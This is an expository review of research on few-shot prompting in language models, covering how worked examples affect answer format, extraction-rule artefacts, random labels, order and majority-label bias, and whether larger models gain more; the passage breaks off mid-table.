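*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested models that take speech as well as text. The instructions already stated the required format, but adding a single example raised the share of outputs that followed it from 60.1% to 98.6% for Phi-4-Multimodal and from 66.8% to 98.0% for BLSP-Emo. Task performance mostly stayed the same. Qwen2-Audio followed the format only about 57% of the time, even with several examples.

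The choice of extraction rule can reverse the comparison between the two imaginary models. Suppose the problems are true-or-false, and the rule accepts only the exact lower-case words "true" and "false". Most of the small model's unreadable outputs are "True." or "False.", while the large model's are long explanations that hit the length limit before they reach a verdict. Applied to the same outputs, a rule that ignores capitals and punctuation might raise the small model's zero-shot readable-answer rate from 0.60 to 0.97, but it would not change the large model's rate. The small model would then gain 0.5 points and the large one still 3.2, so the size interaction would be +2.7.

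Kojima and colleagues observed a reversal of this kind between two prompts rather than two sizes of model. They tested an InstructGPT model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. With a closing phrase designed for the answer format, the model scored 12.7% when asked directly and 54.8% when asked to think step by step. With the plainer phrase "The answer is", it scored 54.3% and 52.3% respectively, so asking for step-by-step thinking lowered the score by 2 points instead of raising it by 42.

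### Which answers are readable

Accuracy among readable answers can be a misleading measure of reasoning because the readable answers may be an unrepresentative subset. Suppose 60 of 100 problems are easy and 40 are hard, and the model can reach the right verdict on 42 of the easy ones and 8 of the hard ones. With no examples, it answers the easy problems in one word but rambles on the hard ones without stating a verdict. Its readable-answer rate is 0.60 and its accuracy among readable answers is 42/60, or 70%. With examples, it states a verdict on all 100 problems and gets 50 right. Its accuracy among readable answers falls to 50% because it now answers the hard problems too, not because its reasoning has become worse.

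Extraction can also recover the wrong answer. If the program picks up a number from the middle of the working, the output counts as readable but incorrect. A readable-answer rate of 100% therefore doesn't guarantee that the program read the answers correctly.

One way to deal with the changing subset is to follow each question separately. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, did this for four instruction-tuned models on nine classification datasets, with five randomly chosen examples in the prompt. They sorted outputs into three groups:

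- outputs that give no permitted label, such as "neutral" when the only choices are positive and negative
- outputs that give a permitted label in wording the scoring program doesn't recognize, such as "none-entailment"
- outputs that the program can read

They then divided the few-shot gain by how each question moved between the groups. If an output went from the first group to the third and was correct, it counted towards the effect of showing the permitted labels. A move from the second group to the third counted towards the effect of showing the wording. Moves in the opposite direction counted against the same effect. The rest of the gain came from questions whose outputs were readable both times. It equals the number of these questions that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong, divided by the total number of questions.

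Showing the labels and wording helped every model on every dataset and accounted for a large part of the total gain. The remaining effect was small and unstable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. Many questions went from wrong to right, but a similar number went from right to wrong. The tasks closest to logic were a partial exception. When ChatGPT judged whether one sentence followed from another, or whether two sentences meant the same thing, the gain on questions where its answers were readable both with and without examples was about as large as the gains from labels and wording.

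This method may overstate the effect of format. A model might fail to give a permitted label because it can't work out the answer. If an example then helps it work out the answer, the improvement still counts as a format effect, because the earlier output had no permitted label. So does an improvement that comes from a lucky guess.

### Boxed answers on GSM8K

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that their scoring program could read the wrong part of the output. They tested instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box with a typesetting command. But OpenCompass, the evaluation software they used, ignored the box and took the last number in the output. In one case, the model correctly boxed 6, but OpenCompass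 extracted 12.

The worked examples hid this problem. They ended with "So the answer is" and the boxed number, so a model that copied them would put its answer last, which is where the program read it. With this scoring, few-shot prompts consistently beat zero-shot ones. When Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the number in the box, zero-shot accuracy rose above all the few-shot scores.

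That comparison wasn't quite fair, because they had corrected only the zero-shot scores. They then applied the corrected scoring to every prompt, using eight examples chosen by seven different methods, on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The few-shot prompts usually did about as well as the zero-shot prompt or worse, although some weaker and older models still gained. Changing the number of examples made little difference. With two Qwen2.5 models, the few prompts that beat zero-shot did so by only about 0.2 points.

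As with the syllogisms, many individual answers changed even though the scores were nearly equal. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 of 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight. Only 91 of the errors were the same.

Cheng and colleagues also tested which parts of the examples produced the original few-shot advantage. They replaced the text of the examples with "xxx", one more part each time, and kept the scoring rule that took the last number.

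| What they replaced | What the examples still contained | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Question, working and closing phrase | Highest of the four |
| Question | Working and closing phrase | Lower |
| Question and working | Closing phrase | Lower again, but still above zero-shot |
| Question, working and closing phrase | Only the repeated instruction | About the same as zero-shot |

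The third row is the most informative because a model can't learn arithmetic from the phrase "So the answer is". The phrase's benefit must therefore come from its effect on where and how the model states its answer. Removing that phrase too eliminated the benefit.

The drops in the other rows are harder to interpret. When an example lacks the question or the working, the model might be less likely to copy its pattern, or it might lose something that helps it reason. The corrected scores favour the first explanation, since complete examples gave the stronger models no advantage once the program read the box. But the replacements were cumulative, so they don't show what the working would have done alone.

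In another test, Cheng and colleagues damaged the examples given to three Qwen2.5 models by replacing half the text, shuffling the words or replacing every word. In most settings accuracy didn't fall much, and the damage affected the largest model least.

Kojima and colleagues had tried something similar in 2022. They took worked examples from CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and used them in prompts for two sets of arithmetic problems. One of these, AQUA-RAT, is also multiple-choice, while MultiArith problems require a number as the answer.

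| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| Examples from CommonsenseQA | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| Examples from the right dataset | 39.0% | 88.2% |

On AQUA-RAT, examples from the wrong dataset raised accuracy by 9.5 points, compared with 16.6 for examples from the right one. On MultiArith, the gains were 9.3 and 70.5 points. Kojima and colleagues took this as a sign that models use examples mostly to infer the repeated format, which matched on AQUA-RAT but not on MultiArith. The evidence is fairly weak because it comes from one model and two tests. The swapped examples also contained written reasoning, so some of their benefit could come from prompting the model to write out steps. Still, they did worse than a single added sentence on both tests.

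### From arithmetic to logic

GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, not logic, and Cheng and colleagues say their findings may not cover other kinds of reasoning. But a similar scoring error could easily occur on a true-or-false logic test. Suppose the scoring program takes the last "true" or "false" in the output, and a model writes, "The statement is false. Max is a drell, and no drell is purple, so it can't be true." The program would record the answer as "true". An example that ended with "Answer: false" would probably prevent this and raise measured accuracy.

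Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, offer more direct evidence on logic. They wrote short questions about geometric figures, such as whether "every triangle is green" implies that every green figure is a triangle. Each of the four versions had 108 questions. One version added facts about the number of sides, another used invented names for the shapes, and a third made the questions negative. The prompt asked for only "yes" or "no", and the few-shot prompt had six examples, three with each answer.

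StableLM 2, a chat model with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 38.4% with no examples and 53.3% with six. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 50.9%, so the model seems to have been guessing even with six examples. Its score with no examples is too low for ordinary guessing, most likely because some of its answers were unreadable. If half of the readable answers were right, the model would have scored 38.4% with about 77% of its answers readable. The six examples seem to have made nearly all of its answers readable without improving its reasoning.

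Several models that had done better without examples got worse with them. RecurrentGemma-2B fell from 68.0% to 58.5%, and Phi-3-mini fell from 65.3% to 56.7%. With examples, Gemma-1.1-2B scored 49.07% on all four versions, the score a model would get by always giving the less common answer. Its answers were presumably all readable, but it probably wasn't doing any reasoning.

*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) found a similar effect in legal reasoning. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave far fewer unreadable answers to multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam when the prompt included an example. The researchers had already made the scoring program as lenient as they could, and some of the zero-shot outputs didn't contain an answer. Asking for the answer in JSON, a standard data format with named fields, also reduced unreadable outputs, even when the prompt had no examples.

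### When examples make answers harder to read

Examples don't always improve the format. Honda and colleagues saw more wrongly formatted answers from GPT-4.1 with hundreds of examples, and this can happen with just one or two. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested five chat models on sorting 200 AG News articles into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology, using prompts with zero to eight examples. Their original scoring program couldn't read many of Llama 3.3 70B's outputs, so they replaced it with one that searched for category names more flexibly. The table shows Llama's readable-answer rate and F1 score under each program.

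| Examples | Readable, original program | Readable, corrected program | F1, original program | F1, corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% | 100% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 60.0% | 100% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 38.0% | 100% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 100% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 24.0% | 98% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 48.5% | 98% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

According to Dwivedi and Soni, the longer prompts led the model to write explanations instead of a single label. Five examples seemed to reduce its F1 score by 0.54 under the original program, but the reduction was only 0.12 under the corrected one. The correction also moved the model's zero-shot result from fourth to first among the five models.

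After the correction, the F1 score was still 0.27 lower with two examples than with none, a difference far too large to be due to the choice of articles. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that examples interfere with a task the model already does well, and that this has nothing to do with format.

That conclusion may be too strong. They limited every output to 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so an explanation could easily end before the model named its category. The corrected program also takes the first category name it finds, regardless of capitalization. If an output about a sports article began by mentioning the World Cup, the program would record "World". It would count this output as readable, so some of the remaining loss may still be a format problem.

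The paper's explanation of the original fault is also puzzling. Its example of an unreadable output is a sentence that ends with the label "World". The original program, as printed in the paper, searches for a category name anywhere in the output, so it should have found this one. The sentence also seems longer than 20 tokens. Finding out what went wrong would require the raw outputs.

The other models' results fit the idea that examples help most when there is a format problem to fix. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini gave readable answers every time, and their best few-shot scores were only 0.04 and 0.05 above their zero-shot scores, differences that were not statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.525 to 0.865 with a single example, then fell back to 0.553 with eight. Dwivedi and Soni think this model could already recognize the topics but needed an example to see how to answer.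 This is plausible, but they don't report how often its answers were readable.

### When the instructions already state the format

Clear instructions can provide much of the same benefit as examples. Long and colleagues found that listing the permitted labels in the instructions improved average scores about as much as five examples did.

Instructions and examples can both fail, though. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models on very simple instructions, varying the style of the answer-option labels. Three examples improved results for 15 models, but the improvement across all 20 wasn't statistically significant. The models still followed some label styles much less reliably than others.

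The best evidence that examples do more than fix the format comes from the date and time questions in *When 1+1 ≠ 2*. The paper compared two zero-shot prompts. One gave minimal instructions, and the other listed the permitted answer formats and explained the conventions for civil time, such as what happens when the clocks change. All the few-shot prompts included the second prompt's instructions, so that prompt is the right baseline for measuring the effect of examples. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions, with the share of answers in a valid format in brackets.

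| Model | Plain zero-shot | Zero-shot, format stated | 2 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0% (56.8%) | 30.2% (100%) | 36.8% (100%) | 41.4% (100%) |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0% (56.2%) | 20.8% (74.0%) | 33.8% (99.6%) | 35.8% (100%) |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 28.0% (54.0%) | 45.0% (100%) | 42.2% (100%) | 46.4% (95.8%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% (29.4%) | 13.2% (64.2%) | 41.0% (96.2%) | 51.8% (93.8%) |

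Fuller instructions account for 18.2 points of Gemma-2-9B's rise from 12.0% to 41.4%, and the eight examples account for the other 11.2. Against the fairer baseline, which uses the fuller instructions without examples, the first two examples add only 6.6 points instead of 24.8, so most of the steep early rise in the shot curve disappears. The 11.2 points are hard to attribute to more readable answers, because every answer was already in a valid format before the examples were added.

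Qwen-2.5-7B shows a much larger effect. Its accuracy among valid answers (overall accuracy divided by the share of valid answers) was 20.6% with the format stated and 55.2% with eight examples. If only the share of valid answers had changed, its overall accuracy would have risen from 13.2% to about 19%, but it rose to 51.8%. By the same calculation, more valid answers account for roughly half of Mistral-7B's 15-point gain. Phi-4 gained almost nothing from examples once the instructions stated the format.

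Accuracy can fall even when formatting improves. On a larger set of computer-generated questions, the fuller instructions raised Phi-4's share of valid answers from 74.6% to 97.8%, but its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 35.8%.

Missing answers distort the results for two stronger models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, because they count as wrong. GPT-5-nano's accuracy seems to fall from 76.6% with two examples to 67.8% with eight, but its results include answers to only 478 of the 500 questions with two examples and 412 with eight. On the questions with answers, its accuracy was 80% with two examples and 82% with eight. Gemini's accuracy also seems to fall, from 71.2% to 63.6%, but it rises from 74% to 77% when missing answers are excluded. The missing questions may have been harder than average, so this doesn't prove that more examples helped, but there is no good evidence that they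 hurt.

The format check accepts any of the five permitted formats, whatever the question asks for, so a model that gives only a date when the question requires an exact time passes the check but gets the answer wrong. Because the examples matched the type of question, they could correct this kind of mistake and raise accuracy without changing the share of valid answers. They could also cause such mistakes. For 25 questions about week numbering, the examples probably showed the wrong format, because the training questions use week labels and the test expects dates.

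Some of the remaining gain may therefore still come from format, and some from conventions that the instructions didn't make clear. The examples contained only questions and answers, so they didn't show the models how to do the calculations, though a model could have inferred a rule by comparing the questions with their answers.

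## What examples teach or disturb beyond format

How much a model can learn from examples depends on what the question leaves out. A deduction problem like the one about Max includes every premise needed to answer it, so the solved problems about Ada and Ivo can't supply any missing facts. They can only show the format, what the labels mean and a way to work through the problem.

In rule induction, the model can learn the rule only from the examples. For instance, if 12 + 3 = 20 and 9 − 4 = 10, then 6 + 6 is probably 17, because both results are 5 higher than in ordinary arithmetic.

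Much of the disagreement about few-shot prompting comes from mixing deductive and inductive tasks. A strong chat model may well do deduction about as accurately without examples, but it needs them for induction.

### The same problems with and without the rule

*MatheMagic* alters the rules of arithmetic and allows a direct comparison because each problem comes in two versions. One explains the changed rule in words, for instance that two digits have swapped places. The other leaves the model to infer the rule from examples. The table shows accuracy with no examples and with 512, averaged over nine kinds of rule change.

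| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9 → 1.8 (−2.1) | 8.8 → 5.4 (−3.4) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 → 16.9 (−0.5) | 43.1 → 39.7 (−3.4) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 19.0 → 31.0 (+12.0) | 47.8 → 50.6 (+2.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 → 38.7 (+19.7) | 63.5 → 72.2 (+8.7) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 19.7 → 49.3 (+29.6) | 69.8 → 73.2 (+3.4) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.7 → 57.6 (+37.9) | 72.2 → 77.1 (+4.9) |
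| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 → 51.1 (+31.3) | 81.7 → 81.8 (+0.1) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 → 47.2 (+27.4) | 71.4 → 76.9 (+5.5) |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 → 65.2 (+46.3) | 83.5 → 86.6 (+3.1) |
| GPT-5 | 19.8 → 87.2 (+67.4) | 83.7 → 96.4 (+12.7) |

Most models start at about 20% accuracy when they have neither the rule nor examples. The changed rule gives the same answer as ordinary arithmetic in about a fifth of the problems, so this starting score isn't a sign of reasoning.

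Models usually scored higher with a one-sentence explanation of the rule than with 512 examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4% with the explanation alone and 47.2% with the examples alone. Only GPT-5 did better with the examples. When the prompt already included the explanation, examples added less than 10 points for every model except GPT-5, and they slightly lowered accuracy for the two smallest.

Whether the gain grows with model size can also depend on whether the examples contain information that the question lacks. With the rule unstated, the gain among the Qwen2.5 models rises from nothing at 1.5 billion parameters to 38 points at 32 billion, then falls to 31 at 72 billion. The same models show no such trend when the rule is stated.

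The errors also changed as Qwen2.5 72B was given more examples. It gave fewer answers from ordinary arithmetic but made more failed attempts at the new rule, so it could detect that the rules were different before it could apply them reliably. More examples did not change its accuracy on one rule, which rotates the digits of each number. Rotating "52" by two places gives "52" again, so the ordinary answer is often right, and the model seems to have kept giving it. Explaining this rule lowered accuracy, perhaps because the explanation led the model to avoid the ordinary answer even when it was right.

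Extra training in mathematics didn't help with learning new rules. With 64 examples and no stated rule, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 34.7%, while the version specialised for mathematics scored 20.4%.

*Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tests deduction in OWL, a formal language for describing categories and how they relate. Adding the inference rules to the prompt consistently helped Qwen3-32B but helped o4-mini much less. The paper attributes this to o4-mini having already learned the rules in training, in which case the longer prompt could even do harm. Worked examples of familiar rules may be redundant for the same reason.

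### When the labels are wrong

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models 16 examples each and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, including some on entailment. For nearly all the models, performance fell by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. If the examples had taught the models how to match answers to questions, the random labels should have done more damage.

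If there are two possible labels, about eight of the 16 randomly labeled examples will still be correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong, using two models on each kind of task. In three of the four cases, the models kept at least 92% of the improvement from correct examples. In the fourth, performance dropped by nearly 10% but was still better than with no examples.

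Other changes did more damage. Replacing the labels with unrelated English words reduced scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly, and replacing the example questions with random sentences reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly showed the models what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to lay them out, and that the models had already learned to match inputs to answers. For example, a model trained on millions of reviews can associate praise with the word "positive" without 16 examples.

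This doesn't settle what happens with multi-step proofs, because the models only chose from a fixed set of answers and wrote no reasoning. Changing "true" to "false" after the Ada problem still leaves an example of a deduction question with a one-word answer, but scrambling a proof removes the steps the example was meant to show.

Min and colleagues discuss later work by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh that did test written reasoning, on tasks such as mathematics problems. Pairing a question with the reasoning for a different question reduced performance considerably, but wrong equations did less harm than expected. The reasoning seems to need some connection to its question, even if the details are wrong.

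There are also exceptions within classification, such as one set of financial sentences on which random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by almost 14 points. Min and colleagues also say that models may rely more on correct labels in synthetic tasks, which include many logic benchmarks. They tested six models, none of which was a chat model. They expected the result to hold for models trained to follow instructions, but left most of that question to future work.

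### Showing how a proof works

Worked proofs could help with deduction by showing a method that the model wouldn't otherwise use. The original PrOntoQA tests only part of deductive reasoning, so Saparov and colleagues extended it in 2023 to a complete set of deduction rules. The extended version, PrOntoQA-OOD, covers six:

| Rule | Small example |
|---|---|
| Implication elimination | Max is a plonk and every plonk is a drell, so Max is a drell. |
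| Conjunction introduction | Max is a drell. Max is striped. So Max is a drell and striped. |
| Conjunction elimination | Max is a drell and striped, so Max is striped. |
| Disjunction introduction | Max is a drell, so Max is a drell or a velk. |
| Proof by cases | Max is a drell or a velk. Every drell is striped and so is every velk. So Max is striped. |
| Proof by contradiction | Every plonk is a drell. Max isn't a drell. If Max were a plonk, Max would be a drell, so Max isn't a plonk. |

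Proof by cases and proof by contradiction need a temporary assumption. A model that only combines the given premises may never write "Suppose Max is a plonk", because that is not one of the premises. A worked example can show that such an assumption is allowed.

Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, tested open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on all six rules, normally with eight worked proofs in the prompt. They report that models began to succeed at proof by cases between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and at proof by contradiction between 1.5 and 1.6 billion. Smaller models could not use these methods even when the prompt demonstrated them.

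The exact thresholds are doubtful. The model just below the threshold for contradiction is the largest GPT-2, from 2019, and the one just above it is Stable LM 2, from 2024. The two are almost the same size but had very different training. GPT-2 was also given only three worked proofs, because eight wouldn't fit into its input, so its failure could be due to its age or to having fewer examples. Since every prompt in this comparison contained examples, the results show which models could follow a demonstrated method, but not how much the examples helped.

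Hsiao and Dutta also trained six of the smallest models on 1,800 worked proofs. Those models then did much better on the first four rules in the table, even with no examples in the prompt. Hsiao and Dutta don't report this improvement for proof by cases or proof by contradiction.

### Learning how to use the evidence

Examples can also show a model what to do with information that is already in the question. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, studied this with a puzzle about a hidden map. In the basic version, 16 fruit names occupy a four-by-four grid that the model never sees. The question describes a walk around the grid by listing 48 to 80 names, each adjacent on the grid to the one listed before it. Six sample moves follow, such as "lime" to "fig", all two steps in the same direction. The model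 must then make the same move from a new fruit.

Each solved example has its own walk, sample moves and answer, with the fruit in different places, so it gives no information about where the fruit are in the test question. Examples still raised accuracy for three Qwen3 base models on all five grid shapes tested, with the gains levelling off towards 32 examples. Examples from grids of a different shape also helped. The scoring program compared only the probabilities of the possible fruit names, so more readable answers can't explain the gain.

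Accuracy depended heavily on the content of the examples. It fell substantially when the researchers removed the walks or the sample moves, and it also fell when they kept the walks but filled in random answers for the sample moves. By contrast, random labels have only a small effect on classification, where a model can already recognize a positive review, for example. It is unlikely to have learned how this puzzle works before seeing the examples.

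Part of what the models learned was a shortcut, which is never to repeat a fruit. A four-by-four grid has eight moves of this kind, and together they use each of the 16 fruit once. The six sample moves use 12 fruit and the question includes a thirteenth, so the answer must be one of the other three. A model that follows this rule can guess right one time in three, instead of one in 16, without working out the map.

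To see how much this shortcut contributed, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the test question, which removes the information about the map but still allows the shortcut. The Qwen3 models were nearly as accurate as before, so most of their gain probably came from eliminating fruit.

Three closed models, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Terra, did more than that. The researchers tested them with 0, 2, 8 and 32 examples and suppressed written reasoning by asking for a single fruit name and cutting off the output at 16 tokens. They also turned the reasoning setting off, or to "low" for Gemini. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples. Shuffling the walk clearly reduced the accuracy of all three models, which means they were using the map. When they chose one of the three remaining fruit, they also picked the right one much more often as the number of examples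 grew.

These gains apply to models that had to answer almost immediately. A strong model might solve the puzzle without examples if it could write out the map first.

Matsutani and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple program, to read the map from the open models' internal activity. It worked about equally well with any number of examples, so the models had the information even when they got the answer wrong. The researchers then erased the map from this activity and measured how much more damage this did than erasing something random. The extra damage was greater with 16 examples than with none in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and 12 of these differences were statistically significant. The examples seem to have made the models use a map they had already formed.

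### Correct examples that lower accuracy

An example can be correct and still make a model less accurate. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define an example's usefulness by what happens when it is removed:

usefulness = accuracy with the full set of examples − accuracy without this one

The result depends on the other examples and on the test questions, whereas correctness depends on the example alone.

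They tested this on ProverQA, a set of deduction problems whose answers are true, false or uncertain. The prompt had eight examples with written reasoning. They altered the examples by adding irrelevant facts and shuffling the premises, but left the reasoning and answers as they were. If an example said that Alice was a famous musician, they might add that Bob was one too. The test questions didn't change. The table gives accuracy on the hardest problems, averaged over five runs with different random selections. The last column is the change in points between the original and the altered examples.

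| Model | No examples | 8 original | 8 altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 | −5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 63.4 | 59.0 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 | −6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.5 | 78.2 | 73.2 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 49.0 | 52.6 | 54.1 | +1.5 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 | −0.2 |
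| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 45.5 | 44.7 | 45.8 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 | −0.5 |

Qiu and colleagues report that altering the examples lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 9.3% and Qwen2.5-72B's by 4.9% relative to their scores with the original examples, or by 6.9 and 3.7 percentage points. Both models still scored more than 10 points higher with altered examples than with none. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that did better with the original examples than with none, but worse with the altered ones than with none.

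They conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable, but the full results don't consistently show this. Qwen2.5-7B lost less than Qwen2.5-14B, and the smallest Gemma and Qwen3.5 models lost nothing. The model's generation seems to matter more than its size. All six Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models lost between 3.7 and 6.9 points, while the newer models all lost less than 2.

With the original examples, four of the older models improved by 15 to 18 points on a pure deduction task, far more than any model gained on average on LogiNumSynth. Some of this could be due to format. The models had to answer in JSON, and if the scoring program couldn't find the answer field, it took the first character that looked like an option letter. But Qwen2.5-14B scored 92% on the easy problems without examples, so it could produce answers the program could read. Format would explain its 18-point gain on the hard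 problems only if longer reasoning made its answers much harder for the program to read, and the paper doesn't report how often answers were readable.

A test on film reviews helps explain how correct examples can lower accuracy. The researchers changed "can" to "can't" in sentences such as "I can say that this film is wonderful" and updated the label from positive to negative. Llama-2-7B classified ordinary test sentences almost perfectly with 32 unaltered examples, but its accuracy was 56.9% with 32 altered ones. On test sentences altered in the same way, it scored 48.0% with unaltered examples and 88.7% with altered ones.

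So the harm came largely from a mismatch between the examples and the test. Even with matching examples, the model didn't beat the 93.6% it scored on the altered sentences with no examples. Matching the examples to the test hurt Gemma-4-2B, whose accuracy on altered sentences fell from 46.1% to 28.8%.

### Losses on a game with stated rules

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) also found that examples lowered accuracy. Fourteen models read the commentary on a football shootout and had to name the winner. The rules were sometimes odd, such as giving a point for each miss or victory to the lowest score. Every question stated its rules in full, so the task was deduction with a little counting. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% with no examples to 81.8% with three.

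The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Albright and colleagues ran the few-shot test on only the half of the zero-shot questions that models had most often got wrong. If all the models had seen the same questions, the zero-shot error rate on that half would be at most 10.8%, twice the overall 5.4%, and it would be that high only if every error fell there. The few-shot error rate was 18.2%, so the choice of questions could explain less than half of the increase.

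The evidence is cleaner for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, because it answered every question correctly without examples. With examples, its accuracy fell to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules.

Little of the loss came from the strange rules, since average accuracy fell by 11.8 points even under ordinary scoring, compared with 14.6 points under the most affected set of rules. Albright and colleagues aren't sure of the cause but suggest that the models weren't familiar with the layout of the few-shot prompt. They don't report how many answers were unreadable, so some of the loss may be a format problem.

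### Label counts and order

How often each label appears in the examples, and where, can also push a model towards a particular answer. In 2021, Zhao et al. and Lu et al. drew attention to how sensitive few-shot prompting is to such details.

**Majority-label bias** is a tendency to give whichever answer is most common in the examples. If three of four examples end in "true", a model that is unsure about Max may say "true" too. The effect on accuracy depends on the test. Suppose a model is unsure about 40 of 100 questions, and the correct answer to 28 of those 40 is "true". It would get 28 of them right by always answering "true" and 12 by always answering "false", a difference of 16 percentage points on the whole test with no change in reasoning. If "true" and "false" were equally common among the 40, the bias wouldn't affect accuracy.

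**Recency bias** is a model's tendency to repeat the answers nearest the end of the prompt. If four examples are labelled true, true, false, false, a model with no clear answer may lean towards "false" even though the labels are balanced.

**Order effects** are changes in the output caused by rearranging the same examples. Putting the Ivo problem before the Ada problem keeps the same information, but the model might answer the Max problem differently. Four examples have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320, so an experiment can try only a small fraction of them.

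Qiu and colleagues describe the effect of position by giving each example a weight for how strongly it influences the answer, with the weights adding up to 1. If two of eight examples are misleading and all eight count equally, the misleading two have a combined weight of 0.25. If the same two come last and have a weight of 0.3 each, their combined weight is 0.6.

In a test of position using the film reviews, 24 of the 32 examples were replaced with altered ones. Llama-2-7B scored 81.1% when the altered examples came first and 77.5% when they came last, which fits recency bias. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 83.4% when they came first and 97.1% when they came last. Llama-3.1-70B scored 100% wherever they were. Putting the most useful example last would therefore have helped one of these models, hurt another and made no difference to the third.

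## Whether larger models gain more

Larger chat models gain more from examples than smaller ones in some experiments and less in others. The results differ partly because researchers measure gains differently. Much of the rest of the disagreement comes from comparing models that differ in more than size, since a newer or differently trained model can have a very different zero-shot accuracy.

### Three ways to measure a gain

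Suppose examples raise a small model's accuracy from 40% to 55% and a large model's from 85% to 92%. The small model gains 15 percentage points and the large one gains 7. But the small model's error rate falls by a quarter, from 60% to 45%, while the large model's falls by almost half, from 15% to 8%.

A third measure is log-odds, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio rises from 0.67 to 1.22 for the small model and from 5.67 to 11.5 for the large one, so the large model gains slightly more in log-odds.

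| Measure | Small model, 40% → 55% | Large model, 85% → 92% | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 7 | Small |
| Share of remaining errors removed | 25% | 47% | Large |
| Change in log-odds | 0.61 | 0.71 | Large |

Percentage points are the natural measure of how many more questions a model will get right, and the claim about GPT-3 was also in points. Their weakness is that a model that already scores 95% can't gain more than 5 points, however well it uses the examples.

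Measuring a gain as the share of errors removed accounts for the fact that accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it can make a tiny change look important. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, though on a 300-question test that means three questions. Log-odds can have the same problem near both 0% and 100%. A rise from 1% to 2% is a gain of 0.70 in log-odds, about the same as a rise from 85% to 92%.

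If both models start above 50% and the one that starts higher also gains more points, its gain is larger on all three measures. If it gains fewer points, the comparison may depend on the measure, so all three are worth calculating.

### Gemma 3 with examples from other tasks

The best recent evidence that larger models gain more comes from *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the LogiNumSynth team). The paper tested twelve chat models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on PrOntoQA, FOLIO, ProofWriter, Logical Deduction, AR-LSAT and GSM8K, with up to four examples in the prompt.

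Unusually, the examples came from a different dataset than the test question. A model might see two ProofWriter deductions and then have to work out the order of books on a shelf. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could carry over a way of reasoning when the subject matter and answer options didn't match.

A search program chose the examples for each test question. One version, BM25, looked for examples that shared words with the question. Another compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A third started with the results of a similar search and favoured those that made the test question most predictable to the model. The instructions in every prompt already gave the answer format, which was brief step-by-step reasoning and a final line in a fixed form.

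The table shows the gains of the three Gemma 3 models with the embedding search, averaged over the datasets that supplied the examples.

| Test | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
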